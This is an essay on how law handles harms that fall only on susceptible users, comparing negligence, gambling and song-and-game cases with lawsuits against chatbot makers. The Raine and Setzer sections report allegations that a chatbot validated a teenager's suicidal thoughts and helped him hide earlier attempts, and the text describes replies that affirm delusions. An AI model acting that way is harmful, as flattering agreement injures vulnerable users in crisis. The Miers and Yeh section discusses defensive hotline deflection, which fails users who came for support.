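# Regulating harms that depend on the vulnerability of the individual user

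## What it means for a harm to depend on the user

Many products and services are safe for nearly all users but dangerous for a few. Most people who bet online lose sums they can afford and stop when they want to, but a person with a gambling disorder may lose everything they own. Chatbots pose the same problem, and a very large number of people use them. An agreeable reply pleases most people but can strengthen a false belief in someone who is losing touch with reality. Courts and legislatures have to decide whether the user, the company that supplies the product, or a regulator must guard against such injuries. They had already reached several conflicting answers for betting and consumer goods before chatbots came into wide use.

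Vulnerability-dependent harm is harm that a product or service causes to susceptible users but rarely or never to others who use it in the same way. Users are susceptible if their condition or circumstances make such harm likely. The condition may last for life, as some illnesses do, or pass within weeks, like the worst of a crisis. Other harms affect anyone exposed. For example, a heater that leaks carbon monoxide poisons whoever is in the room, so its maker can tell that the heater must change without knowing anything about the occupants.

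A harm is vulnerability-dependent when it depends on who uses the product, and a harm can be rare without meeting that condition. If one phone battery in a thousand catches fire, few customers suffer, but any customer could have bought that phone, and the maker can solve the problem by finding the bad batteries. In a packet of peanut biscuits, by contrast, every biscuit is the same, and only people with a peanut allergy are in danger. The maker can warn customers, change the recipe for everybody, find some way of keeping the biscuits from people with the allergy, or accept that a few of those people will be injured. A company whose product does vulnerability-dependent harm faces much the same choices, and each of them burdens somebody.

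An example shows why such harm is easy to miss. Suppose a thousand bereaved people write to the same chatbot in one week, saying that they sometimes sense a dead brother's presence in the room and asking whether this is foolish. The chatbot tells them all that it isn't, that many people feel the same, and that they should trust what the experience means to them. For 999 of them, this reply is reasonable and comforting. The thousandth is a man in the first weeks of a psychotic illness, which makes it hard to tell what is real, and he believes his brother is giving him orders. He takes the reply as confirmation, cuts off contact with the relatives who doubt him, and ends up in hospital.

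Suppose, as a rough illustration, that the reply benefits each of the 999 by 1 point and harms the last man by 200. The total is 799 points, or about 0.8 per user. A more guarded reply, which comforts less and asks what the presence is like, might benefit each of the 999 by half a point and do the last man no harm, for an average of about 0.5. A company that chooses replies by their average effect will choose the one that put a man in hospital, unless it gives his injury about 500 times the weight of one person's comfort. User ratings would not correct the mistake, because the injured man may well give the reply the highest mark, since the chatbot agreed with him.

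A third option is to comfort the 999 and answer the last man with care. This is better than the other two options, but it is possible only if the provider (the company that runs the chatbot service) can tell him from the rest. Much of the legal argument is about whether a provider can identify such a user, and how hard it must try.

The example simplifies by treating the harm as the result of a single reply. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Situating Vulnerability*, observe that the same empathic words may console one user, entrap another and reinforce a delusion in a third, but they attribute most of the harm to the course of a relationship and little of it to any single reply. Small affirmations accumulate, and each can look harmless to a reviewer who reads it alone. An average taken reply by reply would therefore miss the injury even if the sample included the injured man.

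### Kinds of vulnerability

The philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds distinguish three sources of vulnerability, and Xu and colleagues apply their scheme to chatbots. Inherent vulnerability comes from being human, since people fall ill, depend on care and can be hurt emotionally. Everyone has it, but to different degrees. Situational vulnerability comes from a person's context, such as bereavement, poverty, isolation or another person's power over them. Pathogenic vulnerability arises when a response meant to help creates a vulnerability or makes one worse.

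Pathogenic vulnerability complicates any legal remedy. A chatbot built to relieve loneliness may displace friendships that would have relieved it better. Protective measures can go wrong in the same way. Xu and colleagues point out that a colder system may injure users whose distress is tied to being disbelieved. A rule requiring chatbots to turn away everyone who mentions despair would protect some people and leave others worse off, so lawmakers cannot assume that the more restrictive reply is safer.

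Inherent and situational vulnerability often combine in one person. Someone with a lasting mood disorder may be well for years and become unwell after losing a job. For the law, the practical difference is usually between lasting and temporary conditions, because a company can ask about a lasting condition when a customer signs up but can't ask about a divorce that hasn't happened yet. The bioethicist Florencia Luna prefers to speak of "layers" of vulnerability, which a person gains and loses as circumstances change, rather than sort people into vulnerable and ordinary. In her view, people are vulnerable to particular things, so the same man might be hard to mislead about money but very easy to mislead about his dead brother.

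Using a product may itself make a person susceptible to harm from it. In *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027) discuss chatbots that companies offer mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. They observe that legislators protect vulnerable people by group (a protected characteristic such as age), by capacity (a child's immaturity) or by context (a consumer buying goods), and that all of these require somebody to identify the vulnerability in advance. What they call emergent vulnerabilities develop over months of conversation. A user could begin among the 999 and become the thousandth later, partly because of the chatbot. Such harm still fits the definition as long as most people who use the service as heavily are unharmed, but it weakens the company's argument that the user was already vulnerable.

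### What negligence requires

In common-law countries such as England and the United States, a person injured by someone else's carelessness can sue for negligence. The claimant must prove duty, breach, causation and damage.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a person. Without one, a negligence claim fails, however careless the defendant was. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owes a duty to the people it should expect to consume its product. Breach means taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken in the defendant's position. The standard is objective, so a defendant who did their best may still be in breach. Causation requires, as a rule, that the injury would not have happened without the breach (but-for causation). Courts also do not hold a defendant liable for consequences too remote from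 the wrong. Damage means an actual injury of a kind the law recognises. In England, grief or distress alone is generally not enough, and a claimant who suffered no physical injury must usually show a recognised psychiatric illness.

How much care is reasonable depends on how likely an injury is, how serious it would be and how great the burden of preventing it is. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947): a defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the injury and L is the loss. In the invented example, P is one in a thousand and L is 200, so the expected loss is 0.2 points per user. The guarded reply leaves the other users about 0.5 points worse off each, so the provider was not careless. But if it could easily have picked out the one man, B would have dropped to nearly nothing,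 and failing to protect him would have been a breach. Courts rarely calculate like this, and some legal philosophers object to weighing a grave injury to one person against small comforts to many. Still, the example illustrates how much the provider's legal position depends on what it can find out about its users.

The thin-skull rule may seem to settle the matter in the injured man's favour. Under this rule, a wrongdoer must pay for the whole of a fragile victim's injury, even if a sturdier person would only have been bruised. In the English case *Smith v Leech Brain* (1962), molten metal splashed a worker's lip because his employer had given him inadequate protection. The burn set off a cancer in tissue already prone to it, and he died. The employer had to pay for the death, although nobody could have expected the burn to kill him.

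The rule determines how much a wrongdoer pays, so it applies only once there is a wrong. Hot metal burns anyone, so Smith's employer had broken a duty to him whatever the condition of his tissue. When harm depends on the user's vulnerability, there is often no such breach, because the ordinary user does not suffer even a minor injury. The claimant must show on other grounds that the defendant should have guarded against injury to people like him. In *Bourhill v Young* (1943), a woman suffered nervous shock after hearing a fatal motorcycle crash, and the House of Lords held that the rider had owed her no duty. Lord Wright reasoned that the existence of a duty generally depends on a normal standard of susceptibility.

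*Haley v London Electricity Board* (1965) points the other way. Workmen had laid a long-handled hammer across a pavement to fence off a trench. Sighted pedestrians could see it, but a blind man tripped over it and lost his hearing. The House of Lords held the board liable because blind people walked the streets alone often enough for an accident like his to be foreseeable. This is close to a pure case of vulnerability-dependent harm, and the claimant did not need the thin-skull rule to establish liability. For chatbots, the relevant facts are what the company could observe about the individual user and how common such users are.

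### The Setzer and Raine cases

Two deaths have shaped the legal debate. What follows about the boys' conversations comes from their families' side and has the standing of allegation.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, used Character.AI, a service where people talk with invented or imitated characters. He died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, according to The Star's *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy*, a New York Times article of May 2026. His mother, Megan Garcia, brought the first lawsuit against a chatbot company over a user's death. The case settled, so no jury weighed the allegations. Character.AI later changed its safety practices and barred children from its chatbots.

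Adam Raine, who was 16, used ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, from September 2024 until 11 April 2025, the day he died. At first he used it for help with homework. Verfassungsblog's *Chatbots, Teens, and the Lure of AI Sirens* (2025) describes the complaint his parents filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They say that Adam came to confide in ChatGPT about his suffering and his plans, and that it validated his harmful thoughts and helped him hide earlier suicide attempts from his family. They also say that OpenAI's own logs recorded 213 mentions of suicide in his conversations, and that nobody stepped in.

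Their claim closely follows the elements of negligence. They say OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care and breached it by failing to address foreseeable dangers and to warn of them. They also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product, and ask the court to order safeguards, including age verification and automatically ending conversations about self-harm. OpenAI has publicly acknowledged that its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". According to The Star, it replied in court that its technology did not cause the death, that ChatGPT is a service outside product liability law, and that a ban on discussing self-harm would violate the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech.

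Nothing distinguished the bereaved man from the other 999 when he wrote, whereas Adam Raine, according to his parents, repeatedly told the chatbot about his state. If that is right, OpenAI had the information it needed and did not act on it. Their account also resembles the emergent pattern that Teo and colleagues describe, since a boy who came for help with homework grew attached over several months to a friendly, compliant system. A check when he first opened the program would have revealed his age at most.

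More claims have followed. The Star counted more than two dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and other chatbot makers over about eighteen months, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that a court had coordinated some of the ChatGPT cases into a single California proceeding. But lawsuits are a poor guide to how often these harms occur, because they reach the public only when a family finds the transcripts and a lawyer takes the case.

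### How many users show signs of a crisis

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week around 0.15 per cent of active users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and around 0.07 per cent show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania (a state of extreme and often reckless elation or agitation). It also estimated that around 0.15 per cent show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap, so the percentages should not be added together.

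The percentages are small, but they represent many people. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* uses a base of 800 million weekly users to calculate that 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 show signs of psychosis or mania.

OpenAI produced its figures by writing detailed guides to what counts as a sign of each condition, having outside clinicians review its definitions, and using a system that flags matching conversations in real traffic. Nobody examined the users. The company calls the results an initial analysis that may change materially, and explains that a system sensitive enough to find rare cases will also flag some conversations wrongly. Because the conditions are so rare, small errors can greatly distort the estimates. If the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the users who showed no sign of psychosis or mania,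 those mistakes would come to about 0.1 per cent of all users, more than the entire estimate of 0.07 per cent. OpenAI published no error rate alongside the figures. The system can also miss cases, because it cannot flag a person who is planning suicide but does not mention it.

Outside researchers have had the same problem. epocrates, a medical information service, summarised an August 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* that used an AI classifier to find mental health conversations in a public collection of chatbot logs. Comparison with human coding showed that about a third of the conversations it flagged were not mental health conversations. The results also depended on whether the researchers required an explicit request for help or counted any conversation that touched on the subject.

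OpenAI does not appear to have published newer shares, but its audience has grown. It had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026 and, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), more than one billion by September. If the 2025 shares still held, about 1.5 million people a week would show signs of suicidal planning and about 700,000 would show signs of psychosis or mania. That assumption is very uncertain, because both the users and the company's methods may have changed.

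Even perfect figures would count people who show signs of being susceptible, not how many of them a chatbot injured. Many would have been in crisis anyway, and a chatbot may have helped some of them. Chatbots' replies have also changed. In simulated conversations that Transluce, an AI evaluation organisation, ran in 2026, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania far less often than older ones. The estimates do support a finding of foreseeability, because a provider with hundreds of millions of users cannot plausibly say that it did not expect to meet people in these states. The law offers six main answers to the separate question of whether the provider must do anything for them.

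On one view, adults answer for their own choices, and a company that sells a lawful product honestly need not protect them from themselves. On another, a company's duty begins when it knows, or ought to know, that a particular user is in danger. Gambling law adds self-exclusion, which lets a person ask a gambling company to refuse them service for a fixed time and requires the company to comply. Product liability depends on whether the maker designed for the people who would foreseeably use the product, including susceptible users. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires certain online services to assess and reduce risks to their users across the whole service, under the supervision of the regulator Ofcom. Legislators can also ban the exploitation of vulnerable people outright and give special protection to named groups, such as children.

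## The view that adults answer for their own choices

People who hold this view accept that a company must describe its product honestly and must not sell goods that would injure anyone who used them. They object to an extra duty that exists only because some adult customers are easier to hurt. They argue that an adult who bets, drinks or talks to a chatbot through the night has made a choice, and that neither the company nor a court should make it for them.

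### The case against a special duty

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that an adult's own good is not a sufficient reason to coerce them. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, applies much the same principle to chatbots in *The case for treating adults as adults*. It argues that users decide what to ask, which answers to keep and what to do with them, and that the freedom to make mistakes is part of adulthood. It predicts that if distressed adults win their lawsuits, developers will have to treat every user as though they were on suicide watch. Many people would find that insulting, including some who are unwell. A woman who wants to talk about her dead brother may resent having to reassure a company about her state of mind first.

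A special duty may also be unfair to the company. Under negligence law, people are at fault when they fail to act on what they knew or could have found out. A barman can see that a customer is drunk, but a record company doesn't know who is listening or in what state. After a death the warning signs are easy to find, and a jury may forget that the defendant never saw them.

A company that cannot tell its susceptible customers from the rest can protect them only by changing the product for everybody, so other customers may lose something too. Most people lose little when a biscuit is made without peanuts. Songs and conversations are harder to adjust because people differ so much in what disturbs them, and a bleak song that harms one listener may make another feel less alone. When families blamed songs and games for deaths, American judges gave great weight to what other listeners and players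 would lose.

### Songs, games and films

John McCollum was 19 and had a drinking problem and serious emotional difficulties. In October 1984 he took his own life after an evening of listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. His family sued Osbourne and the record company CBS. They alleged that Osbourne had cultivated an audience of troubled adolescents and young adults, that he sang as if speaking to each of them directly, and that the defendants knew or should have known that unstable listeners might harm themselves.

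In *McCollum v. CBS, Inc* (1988), the trial judge had dismissed the claim before hearing any evidence, so the California Court of Appeal assumed the allegations were true and asked whether they would make the defendants liable. The judges held that they would not, mainly because of the First Amendment. The state may punish speech as incitement only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. Osbourne would have had to intend his listeners' imminent suicide, and one listener's unreasonable reaction could not prove that. The judges added that damages can frighten artists as much as prosecution can.

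The judges also held that the defendants owed John no duty of care. Foreseeability is one of several factors in California, and the judges required a very high degree of it because a duty would burden artists so heavily. They called the suicide an irrational response that nobody at CBS had reason to anticipate. They said a free society could not make performers restrict their work to protect "emotionally troubled individuals", because little would survive except work that provoked nobody. Similar suits against Osbourne failed elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *POP/ROCK* (1992) reported that the US Supreme Court let two Georgia rulings in his favour stand without comment in 1992.

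In *Watters v. TSR, Inc.* (1990), Sheila Watters sued TSR, the maker of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons, over the death of her son, Johnny Burnett. She said he had become so absorbed in the game that he lost touch with reality and killed himself. She accused TSR of selling the game to "mentally fragile persons" and failing to warn them. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit decided the case on Kentucky negligence law, without ruling on free speech. TSR had sold more than a million copies, and the judges thought it obvious that the company could not examine every player's mind. The only practical way to keep the game from all fragile people was to stop selling it, and the judges were sure that no Kentucky court would let a jury demand that.

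The judges rejected the claim about warnings for lack of evidence. Kentucky law requires makers to warn of dangers that they know about and users do not. Mrs Watters could show neither that the game was dangerous nor that TSR had reason to think so. Johnny had lived with her all his life and never caused her any trouble. The judges reasoned that if she had not foreseen his death, TSR could not have foreseen it either.

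The same court took up the question again in *James v. Meow Media, Inc* (2002). Michael Carneal, aged 14, had shot dead three students at his Kentucky school and wounded five others. The victims' parents sued companies behind the video games he played, a film he owned and websites he visited, arguing that this material had desensitized him to violence. The judges admitted that the court in *Watters* might have confused two questions: whether an injury was foreseeable, and whether it would cost too much to investigate every customer. They also admitted that it was "not utter craziness" to predict that someone like Carneal existed.

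The judges still found Carneal's reaction "too idiosyncratic" for the companies to have anticipated, because millions of people shoot characters on a screen and at most a handful go on to shoot classmates. They treated the existence of a duty as partly a policy choice and saw several reasons not to impose one. People may usually assume that others will not commit crimes. The companies did not know that Carneal existed, whereas in every comparable case the court could find, a liable defendant had known of the particular person's dangerous tendency. Finally, the judges wanted legislators to set any limits on what children may see, because nobody could tell from a verdict which precaution the jury had found missing.

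These rulings support adult autonomy less than they may appear to. John McCollum was an adult, but Carneal was a child, and the record in *Watters* did not give Johnny's age. The judges relied mainly on the value of speech and on how little the makers could know. They also treated the susceptible person as a freak occurrence. Susceptible chatbot users are hard to describe that way if OpenAI's estimates are even roughly right, since they imply that more than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. On numbers alone, a chatbot provider is closer to the electricity board in *Haley*, which should have expected blind pedestrians, than to the makers of the games Carneal played.

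### Suicide as an intervening act

A careless defendant can escape liability if a later, independent event breaks the chain of causation between the carelessness and the injury. Lawyers call such an event an intervening or superseding cause, and courts have traditionally treated suicide as one. In *Watters*, the Sixth Circuit gave this as a separate reason for rejecting the claim, citing the US Supreme Court's decision in *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1882). In that case, a passenger hurt in a railway collision had taken his own life eight months later, and the railway did not have to pay for his death. The rule combines a prediction that suicide is too rare for the wrongdoer to expect with a moral judgement that the person who commits the act is responsible for it. The law professor Brian Downing observes that courts still tend to blame only the dead person and excuse the people and products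 involved beforehand.

The Sixth Circuit listed the main exceptions. A jailer or other custodian may be liable for negligently failing to protect someone known to be suicidal. Workers' compensation may be owed if an injury at work caused a mental disorder without which the worker would not have died. A defendant may also be liable if the person was delirious or insane and either could not understand the act or could not resist the impulse. None of these exceptions applied to Johnny Burnett. The last might apply to an acutely psychotic user, but the family would still have to prove that the company breached its duty.

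English courts have narrowed the rule further. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner of sound mind whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The House of Lords held the police liable but halved the damages because he was partly responsible. The police had a duty to guard against exactly this act, so the act could not excuse their failure to do so. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot company. If the company has no duty to protect a user from suicide, the intervening-act rule gives it a second defence, but if it does have that duty, the rule gives it little protection.

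### The gambler and the casino

Harry Kakavas lost A$20.5 million playing baccarat at Crown's casino in Melbourne between June 2005 and August 2006. A psychologist had diagnosed him as a pathological gambler in 1996, and Crown knew he had received treatment. He had once excluded himself from the casino, and he had gone to prison for a fraud he blamed on gambling. Crown kept him out for years afterwards. In 2004 its managers heard he was betting heavily in Las Vegas and invited him back on condition that a psychologist or psychiatrist cleared him. The psychologist who had treated him refused, and a senior Crown employee then urged Kakavas to "try any psychologist". Another psychologist wrote that she could not assess his suitability, but passed on his assurance that he had overcome his problem. Crown readmitted him and gave him the loss rebates and private jet flights it offered its biggest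 customers.

In *Kakavas v Crown Melbourne Limited* (2013), Kakavas relied on equity rather than negligence in the High Court of Australia. Equity is a body of rules under which a court can undo a bargain if one side has unconscionably exploited the other. Kakavas had to show that he had a special disadvantage, one that seriously affected his ability to judge his own interests, and that Crown had knowingly taken advantage of it. All seven judges rejected his claim.

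The expert witnesses had disagreed about the disadvantage. One thought that Kakavas found it virtually impossible to resist a casino's inducements. Another thought that a pathological gambler finds it harder to stop but can still decide to. The trial judge had in effect accepted the second opinion, and the High Court built on it. The High Court reasoned that even if Kakavas lost control at the table, he was not gambling when he decided to go there, and he had stayed away when it suited him. High rollers present themselves as people who can afford to lose, and the judges thought that privacy and autonomy entitled each of them to call his motives "no one else's business". They quoted with approval the trial judge's remark that, without legislation, a casino has no general duty to protect gamblers from themselves.

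Kakavas argued that Crown had enough warning signs to make further inquiries, but the High Court of Australia held that such constructive knowledge was not enough for a claim of this kind. He needed to prove that Crown actually knew of his disability, or had deliberately avoided finding out, and that it had acted in "a predatory state of mind" rather than with indifference to his interests. The judges saw Crown's demand for a psychologist's report as a precaution against a lawsuit he had threatened, which was a reading of the evidence generous to Crown.

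*Kakavas* is the strongest authority for leaving adults to their choices, but its reach is limited. The judgment leaves open much of what a negligence claim would raise, because a company can be careless without being predatory. The English gamblers in *Calvert* and *Gibson* brought claims of that kind. The judges in *Kakavas* also named people whom a casino might victimise, including gamblers who were evidently drunk, adolescent, senile or incompetent. They stressed that a gambler and a casino each openly try to take the other's money. Most people who open a chatbot, by contrast, expect it to be on their side.

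### OpenAI's answer to the Raine complaint

OpenAI answered the Raine family's complaint on 25 November 2025. According to Claims Journal (2025), it called Adam's death a tragedy but argued that a full reading of his chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot he had recurring suicidal thoughts and other serious risk factors for several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that, according to the filing, Adam told ChatGPT in his last weeks that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted.

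According to TechSpot, OpenAI also blamed his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT. OpenAI's terms forbade users to ask for advice about self-harm and told them not to treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of truth. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the same day, the company promised to argue its case respectfully and with care for the facts. It also said that the family's complaint quoted the chats selectively, though both accounts come from parties to the lawsuit.

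Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation, because OpenAI is not liable if he would have died anyway. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI owed him no care, since a boy with that history needed more care than most. The hundred referrals are evidence that OpenAI took a precaution, but they also suggest that its software detected distress a hundred times, which makes it hard for the company to argue that it could not see his condition. The terms of use can also count against OpenAI, because a company usually forbids only what it expects some people to do.

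Adam was also 16, and FIRE's argument is about adults, which limits its use in several of the pending cases. Tech Justice Law, a group that represents families, filed three more suits against OpenAI in October 2026, one of which concerns the death of a 15-year-old.

### Whether liability makes chatbots less helpful

In *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, law professor Jess Miers and law student Ray Yeh argue that lawsuits would hurt the people they are meant to protect. They point out that nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek help. Some are ashamed, and others fear for their careers or worry that calling a crisis line will bring the police. More than a million people a week seek emotional support from general-purpose chatbots, with which they can speak candidly because no human is judging them.

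Miers and Yeh expect providers to act defensively if courts can hold them liable for any conversation later linked to harm. Techdirt (2026), in a commentary on their article, adds that providers cannot reliably predict which conversations those will be, since even clinicians who specialise in suicide prevention often cannot predict suicide. Miers and Yeh argue that the safe course for a provider is therefore to give the number of 988, the American crisis line, at any sign of distress, or to end the conversation. This shames some users and deepens their hopelessness, while others already know the number and came for something else. Miers and Yeh note that Question, Persuade, Refer, a standard prevention method, begins with trust and open conversation before offering a referral.

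They also predict that companies will invest less in recognising suicidal users if doing so creates legal risk. They argue that social media companies drove people to places with less support by restricting discussion of suicide under similar pressure. As a remedy, they suggest considering a liability shield like Section 230, the American statute that protects online platforms from most claims over what their users post.

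The economic argument is sound but incomplete. In the invented example of the thousand bereaved users, a provider that had to pay for the one injury but earned nothing extra from comforting the other users would choose the guarded reply, even though it did less good overall. People who miss out on help hardly ever sue. But a provider with no liability pays nothing for the injury, so it will choose whatever keeps most users happy, even where a modest precaution would have saved the one man and barely affected anyone else.

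The evidence of benefit is weaker than Miers and Yeh suggest. They cite a study of more than 1,000 Replika users in which 30 said that it had helped them avoid suicide. They call Replika a general-purpose chatbot, although its maker markets it as a companion. They also cite a survey of people aged 12 to 21, in which 13 per cent had asked chatbots for mental health advice and more than 92 per cent of those had found it helpful. Both findings rely on users' own reports, and one would expect most users to be satisfied with a service that harms only a few. Still, the 30 reports of avoided suicide are a reason for lawmakers to be careful.

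Miers and Yeh also make California's new law, SB 243, sound blunter than it is. According to Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, the law requires providers to have systems for detecting suicidal ideation and to refer suicidal users to crisis services. By that description, a chatbot can refer a user and continue the conversation. When Miers and Yeh describe chatbots answering every sad remark with a hotline number, they are predicting how nervous companies will behave. Downing similarly expects more warnings and shutdowns, and a safer but less useful product. Their fear that improvement would stall has not come true so far. Transluce found the newest models much less likely to reinforce delusions than older ones, and companies developed those models while the number of lawsuits was growing.

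### A song does not answer its listener

The family in *McCollum* had relied on *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), in which a radio station had offered prizes to the first listener to reach a disc jockey driving around Los Angeles. Two teenagers racing to find the disc jockey forced another motorist off the road, killing him, and the California Supreme Court upheld the station's liability. The California Court of Appeal thought Osbourne's position quite different because he had made his records years earlier and there had been "no dynamic interaction with, or live importuning of, particular listeners".

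That distinction now helps the families. A chatbot composes its reply to what one person has just written, and may do so every day for months. TSR could not examine its players' minds, and the makers of Carneal's games did not know that he existed, but a chatbot provider receives every word its users type and usually has an account and a record of past conversations. The argument about loss to everyone else is also weaker, because a chatbot can comfort most users and answer differently when one describes a plan to die. When Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, the company compared her case to the Osbourne litigation, as the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* reports, but the judge let her main claims proceed.

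Defenders reply that interaction gives the user more control. FIRE argues that each prompt is an expressive choice, and that the First Amendment protects an adult's exchange with an AI system as it protects reading a subversive book. This argument is persuasive for a novelist who asks for a despairing monologue, but less so for a man who can no longer tell what is real, because his judgement has failed. The First Amendment also does not protect every injury done with words, as the judges in *Weirum* held and those in *McCollum* accepted.

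Some defenders of this view doubt that the problem is new. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* describes ELIZA, a 1960s program that did little more than repeat users' statements back to them. Its creator's secretary became so engaged with it that she asked him to leave the room. The story supports the claim that people bring their own needs to a machine, but it also means that developers have known for sixty years how readily people confide in one.

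A better reply is that a company may read a user's words and still not know what danger he is in. That defence is fair when the words are ambiguous, as the bereaved man's were, but poor when the company has already noticed the individual. *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) recounts that OpenAI saw concerning behaviour by a user in British Columbia, suspended her account in June 2025, and debated internally before deciding not to tell the authorities.

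Defenders of this view can still object on grounds of privacy. A duty to protect susceptible users would push companies to search intimate conversations for signs of illness, and people who knew that might stop confiding. The objection is weaker because companies already search conversations, as OpenAI did to estimate how many of its users are in crisis.

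## The view that a duty begins when the company knows

Under this view, a company may treat customers as ordinary adults until it learns, or ought to have learned, that one of them is in danger. From then on, it owes that person more care than it owes the rest. The makers of *Dungeons & Dragons* would not owe this extra care to a player they had never heard of, because they could not protect that player. A company that knew a particular customer was in danger would have to do more than carry on as before.

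English judges accepted the principle for employers in *Paris v Stepney Borough Council* (1951). Mr Paris, a fitter in a council garage, had only one good eye, and the council knew this from a medical examination. He was hammering at a bolt under a vehicle when a chip of metal flew into his good eye and blinded him. Garages did not usually give goggles to men doing this work, and the council had given him none. The House of Lords held the council liable by three votes to two. The majority reasoned that an employer owes its duty to each worker individually, and must consider how badly an accident would injure that worker.

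The decision fits Learned Hand's formula. A chip was no more likely to hit Paris than his workmates, but an eye injury would harm him far more. Suppose the chance of an eye injury is one in a thousand, losing one of two good eyes counts as 100 points lost, and total blindness counts as 1,000. The expected loss is 0.1 points for a workmate and 1 point for Paris. If the expense and inconvenience of goggles count as half a point, the council could reasonably leave the workmates without them, but not Paris.

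This case was easier than most claims by susceptible users for two reasons. The work was dangerous for everyone, because flying metal can injure any eye. Also, nobody doubted that an employer owes its workers a duty of care, so the only question was how much care the employer owed Paris. By contrast, a gambler who sues a bookmaker must first prove that the bookmaker owed a duty at all.

### The English gambling cases

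Graham Calvert was a successful greyhound trainer who became a pathological gambler. In 2006 he asked the bookmaker William Hill to shut him out of telephone betting for six months. An employee agreed, but the company failed to do it. Calvert kept betting by telephone, including £347,000 on the United States to win golf's Ryder Cup, and lost about £2 million.

In *Calvert v William Hill* (2008), the High Court judge refused to hold that bookmakers owe a general duty to problem gamblers, but he found that William Hill owed Calvert a narrower one. Calvert had asked the company to bar him from its telephone service for six months, and by promising to do so it had taken responsibility for keeping him out. William Hill broke that duty, but Calvert still lost because the judge found that he would have bet elsewhere and ruined himself anyway, though more slowly. On appeal, Calvert's lawyers argued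 that the company should at least pay for what he lost during the promised exclusion. The Court of Appeal refused to separate those losses from the ruin he would have suffered anyway.

*Calvert* therefore supports this view only in part. William Hill knew about Calvert's gambling problem because he had told the company, but its duty came from the promise it made him. An operator that is told of a similar problem but makes no promise could argue that it has no duty.

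Lee Gibson never asked Betfair to exclude him (SBC News, 2024). He owned a large portfolio of rented properties, and over ten years he lost £1,480,728.84 on Betfair's exchange, mainly on football, according to CMS's *High Court dismisses claim against Betfair*. The psychiatrists on both sides agreed that he had a gambling disorder, which Clifford Chance (2025) describes as moderate. His case depended on whether Betfair knew, or should have known, that he had the disorder.

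The Court of Appeal's *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)* (2025) lists the many warning signs Gibson's lawyers could point to. Gibson had placed at least 20,000 bets in six years, some on obscure matches, and sometimes staked £20,000 on the exact score of a single game. On some days he lost more than £30,000. Betfair knew that he was selling and remortgaging properties. It had also given him a personal manager, as it did for its most valuable customers, and that manager received regular reports on which of these customers had lost the most that day.

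Betfair had asked questions too, mostly because the law requires operators to check for money laundering. In June 2018, when Gibson had lost about £1 million, it suspended his account and asked where the money came from. Staff were not satisfied at first, but Betfair reopened the account after Gibson estimated his yearly profits and told them about three houses he had sold. His manager asked whether he was comfortable with what he was spending, and he said he was.

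In December 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld the trial judge's finding that Betfair neither knew nor ought to have known of Gibson's disorder. He had not disclosed his problem, appeared able to afford his losses, and had misled the company. The judges said the issue was what his information showed Betfair, not what he could really afford. They also accepted that an operator would have found it very hard to identify a dishonest problem gambler from betting data alone. Because Gibson was challenging a finding of fact, he had to show that no reasonable judge could have reached it, which few appellants manage to do.

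The trial judge had also ruled that Betfair owed Gibson no relevant duty, and that Gibson would have gambled just as much elsewhere if Betfair had stopped him. The Court of Appeal declined to say whether either ruling was right. It also left open whether data analysis could detect a problem gambler today, because the events in the case ended in 2019. That question could become important because a company is treated as knowing what it ought to have found out, so better detection tools expand what it is treated as knowing.

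Gibson's concealment hurt his case badly, which is uncomfortable because the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual lists lying to hide how much one gambles among the criteria for gambling disorder. A defence that the customer hid his condition will therefore succeed against many people who have it. In fairness to Betfair, it did ask, and it had documents that seemed to answer the question. But a man who cannot stop gambling will usually say he is comfortable with it if he would otherwise lose his account.

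Luke Ashton died by suicide in April 2021, aged 40. In the month before, he had lost around £5,500 over about 1,000 bets, according to The Independent's *Betfair ‘failed to adequately protect’ gambler who took own life* (2026). His widow, Annie, sued the company that trades as Betfair for £846,478. Claims Journal's *UK’s Betfair Fighting Landmark Lawsuit on Duty of Care to Gamblers* (2026) reported the family's allegations that Betfair had encouraged him to bet, worsened a gambling disorder, and caused or materially contributed to his death. Betfair denied the allegations.

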